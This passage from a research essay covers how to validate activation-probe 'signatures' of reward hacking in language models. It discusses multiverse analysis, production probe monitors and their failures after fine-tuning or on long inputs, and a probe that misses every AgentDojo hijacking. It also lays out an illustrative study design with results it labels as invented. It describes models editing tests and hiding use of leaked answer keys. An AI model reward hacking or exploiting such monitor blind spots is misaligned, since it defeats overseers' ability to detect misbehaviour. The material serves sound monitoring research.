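Specifications can agree because they share an error. Mahale's largest random circuits always led to the same claim, so a filing based on them would have a modal share of 100% and pass at any tolerance, even though random connections contain no information about how the model does the task. Probes that all detect answer length could pass in the same way.

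Mahale would presumably reply that the rule measures consistency, and that a regulator can apply it without deciding which analytic choice is correct. That is an advantage for an agency with few interpretability experts. But if the rule measures consistency, filability is at most a necessary condition. Other tests, such as a comparison with random circuits or with a detector that reads only the text, have to show that the agreement across specifications reflects something real.

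A vaguer claim also passes more easily. Merging two possible claims into one can never lower the modal share, because the most common claim keeps all its specifications and may gain others. In Mahale's explanations for affected people, the modal share was 48% with eight possible claims, 49% with four and 73% with two. If the only possible claim were "some part of the model does this", the modal share would be 100%.

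Mahale reported three levels of detail for each audience, and none reached 80%, so vagueness was not enough to make these explanations pass. Researchers testing a signature can guard against vagueness by fixing the claim before the analysis and naming a result that would contradict it. For example, "A probe beats a text detector by at least 0.05 AUROC in a new family" could easily turn out false, while almost any result would be consistent with "Activations contain information about hacking."

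The hardest objection is that the company chooses the grid. A company that accepted only circuits of 5,000 or more connections, which all led to the same claim in Mahale's study, would report perfect agreement. It could defend this choice because these circuits were also the most accurate.

If a company has to cite a published source for every option, an eccentric grid is harder to justify, but the company can still leave out inconvenient options. Independent analysts could propose the options instead, or a regulator could fix some of them. A regulator who looked only at the circuits could fix the wrong ones. In Mahale's grid, the metric affected the claims most, but it explained less than 1% of the variation in circuit size. The combination of how the analyst altered the text and how they switched off connections explained 79%.

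Published software also limits which options the grid can include. Mahale's library did not support one defensible way to switch off connections, so the study left it out. Adding options that mostly agree with the most common claim would lower the flip rate, so this omission does not make the measured rate a lower bound, although Mahale describes it as one.

### A monitor for one model

The amount of evidence required for a signature depends on how it will be used. A developer monitoring its own model doesn't need the signature to appear in other developers' models.

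OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind. Activation classifiers check every token that the company's most capable models generate in reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. They pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power and examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

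OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) calls the activation probes "Layer 0". The layers above include a reviewing model and an investigative agent. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of its current internal traffic. These are the right kinds of test for this use, because the probes have to keep working as training changes OpenAI's own models but don't have to work on Llama.

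Probes often fail to stay accurate when the model they were trained on is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four properties, including harmful requests and personal information, on one Gemma and one Qwen model, then applied them, unchanged, to updated versions of the same models. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of tests. Fine-tuning with adapters lowered it that much in 43% of tests, and in 54% when the underlying model was also quantized.

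AUROC understated how much fine-tuning degraded the probes. For those that detect high-stakes situations, median AUROC fell by 0.014, but median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. Duan recommends rechecking monitors by default after any fine-tuning. The signal usually remained in a shifted form. In a targeted test, realigning the activations without new labels repaired all 111 stale probes that needed it.

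*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar loss of about 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC when Qwen2.5-3B was trained further to refuse requests. The GPT-OSS monitor that Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested kept working after its one small update, but given these losses, surviving one update is weak evidence that a monitor will survive the next.

A probe can fail when its inputs change, even if the model stays the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes for detecting misuse that failed on inputs much longer than those in training. New probe designs handled the longer inputs, but generalizing broadly also required more varied training data. Google drew on this work when it deployed probes in Gemini.

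A monitor also needs enough honest examples to set its threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a simple minimum. Suppose the analyst scores $m$ independent honest tasks and sets the threshold at the highest score. If that threshold would flag more than a share $f$ of honest tasks in general, then all $m$ must have scored below the top $f$, which has a probability of at most $(1-f)^m$. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is no higher than $f$, the analyst needs

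$$(1-f)^m \leq 0.05$$

Setting a threshold takes 59 honest tasks for a false-positive rate of 5%, and 299 for 1%. Repeated attempts at the same task count as one task. One of Gao's tests, on a web-browsing agent, had only 23 independent honest tasks, so Gao set no threshold.

### A scientific claim and a regulatory filing

"Reward hacking has a characteristic signature in language models" is a claim about models in general, so it needs evidence from model families that were not used to develop the method. The detector can be refitted to each family, because the claim is that models share a signature, not that one detector works on all of them. The pattern must also appear under different analysis specifications, or it may be an artifact of one analysis.

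A regulatory filing may concern a single system, so other families are irrelevant to it. But officials who rely on the filing usually won't repeat the analysis, so they need to know that a second competent analyst would have filed something compatible. Filability addresses this directly. A many-analysts study would address it better, since the company would not choose the other analysts' methods, but running one for every filing would be impractical.

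### The price of being too strict or too lax

A strict standard can rule out useful signals. Gao tested detectors on a benchmark of high-stakes requests, with a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of ordinary ones. A detector that used only the text caught 38% of the high-stakes requests, and adding activations raised this to 64%, a gain of 26 percentage points. Gao had set a minimum of 80% in advance, so the combined detector failed despite the improvement.

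A lax standard can give false assurance. Gao also tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures whether malicious text can hijack an AI agent. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, which many papers would report as a success, but at its 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instructions.

The balance depends on what each mistake costs. Let $q$ be the probability that a signature works in a new model, $D$ the cost of discarding one that works, and $A$ the cost of relying on one that doesn't. Relying on it has the lower expected cost when

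$$q > \frac{A}{A + D}$$

If false assurance is nine times as harmful as a lost signal, $q$ has to exceed 0.9. If the two are equally harmful, 0.5 is enough. For a probe that only sends extra cases to a human reviewer, $A$ is small, because the other checks remain. It is much larger if a company stops reviewing cases that the probe doesn't flag. The modal share can't be used as $q$, because it isn't a probability.

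Researchers can limit what they claim for a signal instead of discarding it. Gao distinguishes three levels of claim: (1) a probe can read the property from activations, (2) a detector that uses activations outperforms a comparable one that doesn't, and (3) a fixed alarm rule works on new data. Two of Gao's four tests supported the second level, two supported only the first, and none supported the third. The high-stakes detector reached the second level, which justifies developing it further but not relying on it alone.

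### A worked design

The following design for a cross-family study is illustrative, and its results are invented. A team studies eight families with two sizes of model in each, so 16 models. Each model attempts three tasks:

- coding problems where it can edit the tests
- coding problems where the tests have gaps
- quiz questions where the answer key has leaked into the prompt, and the written reasoning may hide that the model used it

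That makes 48 combinations of model and task. The team collects 1,000 test answers for each, or 48,000 in all.

The team holds out three randomly chosen families and develops the method on the other five. If one family's models were trained on another's output, both families go on the same side of the split.

The claim to test is that, in a model family not used to develop the method, an activation detector separates attempted shortcuts from honest answers to the same problems better than a text-only detector does.

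The team pairs each of the 540 detector designs counted earlier with each of four metrics, which gives 2,160 specifications. The metrics are AUROC, recall at a 1% false positive rate, recall at a 5% false positive rate, and balanced accuracy at a preset threshold. Because the metrics measure different things, the team computes a separate modal share for each one across the 540 designs.

The text baseline is a small text model given the same labeled answers as the activation detector. For each new family, the team either refits both or freezes both.

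For the causal test, the team names one of the 540 detectors in advance and removes its direction from the held-out models. It then compares the resulting hacking rate with the average rate after removing five control directions.

#### What the team fixes in advance

Pre-registration means publishing a time-stamped plan before seeing the results, which prevents a team from choosing a rule that its results happen to satisfy. Mahale logged every change to the plan, with its date and whether the decision came before or after seeing the affected result. Before running any of the methods, Mahale had also set the rule for excluding those that crashed.

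Keeping to a plan can leave a test inconclusive, as happened with Gao's AgentDojo test. The plan required at least 40 successful hijackings, but the test produced 38, so Gao reported the data as insufficient and did not run more cases.

Pre-registering a poor comparison doesn't make it a good one. Mahale's pre-registered comparison with random circuits suggested the wrong conclusion, which a later comparison between circuits of equal size corrected. Reporting both results, each clearly labeled as planned or added later, lets readers judge them.

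The team drops any combination of model and task with fewer than 50 hacks. If a family loses more than three of its six combinations, the team reports the family as untested. It also drops any detector design that can't recognize false statements in the development models.

The **smallest effect of interest** is the smallest improvement that would matter in practice. With enough answers, even a gain of 0.003 AUROC could be statistically significant, but it would be too small to justify building a monitor. The team chooses 0.05 for AUROC and balanced accuracy, and 10 percentage points for recall. Duan also used 0.05 to define a serious drop, and checked that the main contrast held for cut-offs from 0.03 to 0.07.

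If the text detector already has an AUROC of 0.97, no activation detector can beat it by the required minimum of 0.05. That is appropriate for testing whether activations add anything, but the tasks then have to include hacks that are hard to see in the text, such as those in the quiz questions.

**Decision rules.** For each specification, the team averages the gain over a family's six combinations and computes a 95% interval. The specification holds in that family if the whole interval is above the smallest effect of interest. It succeeds overall if it holds in all three held-out families. With a tolerance of 0.10, the verdict is:

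- **Holds broadly** if at least 90% of specifications succeed both when refitted and when frozen.
- **Holds only when refitted** if at least 90% succeed when refitted but fewer do when frozen.
- **Depends on the analysis** if more than 10% but fewer than 90% succeed when refitted.
- **Does not hold** if 10% or fewer succeed when refitted.

The team judges the refitted test by AUROC and the frozen test by balanced accuracy, because balanced accuracy is the only one of the four metrics that uses a threshold set before the new family's answers are available. For the frozen test, the team fits a map between models on ordinary text and uses it to transfer a detector from one development model named in the plan.

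These rules count inconclusive specifications as failures, so the team also reports how many there were. A verdict of "does not hold" would be little evidence against the claim if most of the intervals were too wide to be conclusive.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) is a smaller-scale example of fixing choices before testing. The researchers used the original model to pick a layer for each of ten probes, then kept those layers fixed when they applied the probes to a specially trained version. The team here does the same with whole model families.

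#### Why stored activations keep the cost low

Running 2,160 specifications on 48 combinations gives 103,680 results, but the team can reduce the computation by reusing the stored activations for every detector. Recording the activations also adds little delay. When Gao captured one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the delay was too small to measure for single requests and 0.067% for batches of eight.

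If there are as many training examples as test answers, and each text has 1,000 tokens, storing four layers with 4,096 numbers per token takes about 3.1 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. The metrics require no extra fitting, so the refitted test requires 540 × 48 = 25,920 detectors. At one second each, a single processor core could fit them in about seven hours. Repeating the fits with 500 sets of shuffled labels would take 64 cores a little over two days.

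Other parts of the study take more work. The team has to label 48,000 answers and train sparse autoencoders for any model without public ones. The causal test can't use stored activations, because removing a direction changes what the model writes. With 400 problems per task, six held-out models and six directions (the hacking direction and five controls), it requires 43,200 new answers. Testing all 540 hacking directions would require almost four million, so the plan specifies only one.

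#### Three invented outcomes

The table shows how three signatures might fare in the held-out families. Except in the last two rows, each entry is the number of specifications, out of 540, that succeed in all three families.

| Test | Signature A | Signature B | Signature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted, AUROC | 513 (95%) | 502 (93%) | 297 (55%) |
| Refitted, recall at 1% false positives | 394 (73%) | 421 (78%) | 151 (28%) |
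| Refitted, recall at 5% false positives | 470 (87%) | 464 (86%) | 232 (43%) |
| Refitted, balanced accuracy | 497 (92%) | 491 (91%) | 243 (45%) |
| Frozen, balanced accuracy | 491 (91%) | 49 (9%) | 38 (7%) |
| Fall in hacking beyond controls, by family (percentage points) | 14, 17, 21 | 4, 15, 18 | 2, 9, 16 |
| Verdict | Holds broadly | Holds only when refitted | Depends on the analysis |

Signature A passes both tests, so the team can say that the detector also works in new families where nobody has labeled any hacks. The evidence that it works broadly is still limited, because three successes in three families are compatible with a signature that holds in only 37% of families. The recall results are also less robust, with only 73% of specifications succeeding at 1% false positives. Anyone who wants a strict monitor should therefore validate the particular detector they plan to use.

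Signature B works if the analyst has labeled hacks from the new model. A developer could build the detector this way for its own model, but an outsider could not transfer the finished detector to a model whose hacks nobody has seen. If a frozen detector performs poorly at its original threshold on a new model, the team should check its AUROC. If the AUROC is still high, the threshold has probably shifted, and resetting it on ordinary requests may be enough. If the AUROC has also collapsed, the map or the direction has failed.

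If 10 points is the smallest fall in hacking that matters, the causal test shows that removing the direction reduces hacking enough in two families but not in the third. So the team can claim that B detects hacking in all three families, but not that the direction contributes to it in all three.

Signature C has a modal share of 55% on AUROC and a flip rate of 0.50. The source of the training examples explains much of the disagreement.

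| Source of training examples | Specifications that succeed, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Hacks the model learned in reinforcement learning | 171 (95%) |
| Hacks that a prompt permitted | 99 (55%) |
| Contrasting sentences about other topics | 27 (15%) |

Comparing only specifications with the same source lowers the flip rate to 0.28. The team might now propose a narrower claim, that the signature appears when the detector is trained on hacks the model learned in training. This may well be true, but the team would have chosen the claim after seeing the held-out families, so they would need to test it on new ones.

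Without the multiverse analysis, signature C could easily have been published as a success. An analyst who picked one specification at random would have had a 55% chance of a positive result, and one who tried three and reported the best would have had a 91% chance.

### What a report should include

Lan and colleagues recommend that interpretability studies include tests on random baselines, causal interventions and cases where the method failed. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor, and they advise keeping requirements to a justified minimum. For a signature claim, that minimum might be:

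- the exact claim, its intended use, and a result that would contradict it
- every family the team tried, including those with too few hacks to judge
- what counts as a hack, who wrote the texts and who labeled them
- whether the test was refitted or frozen, and what data from the new model the team used
- the full grid, the reason for each option, and how many specifications gave no result
- the modal share and flip rate for each metric, model and task
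- the results of a text-only detector, shuffled labels and an untrained network
- recall at a stated false-positive rate, with the number of independent honest tasks behind the threshold
- the effect of removing the direction and the control directions, or a statement that nobody tested this
- the date of the plan and every later change, with whether the team had already seen the affected results
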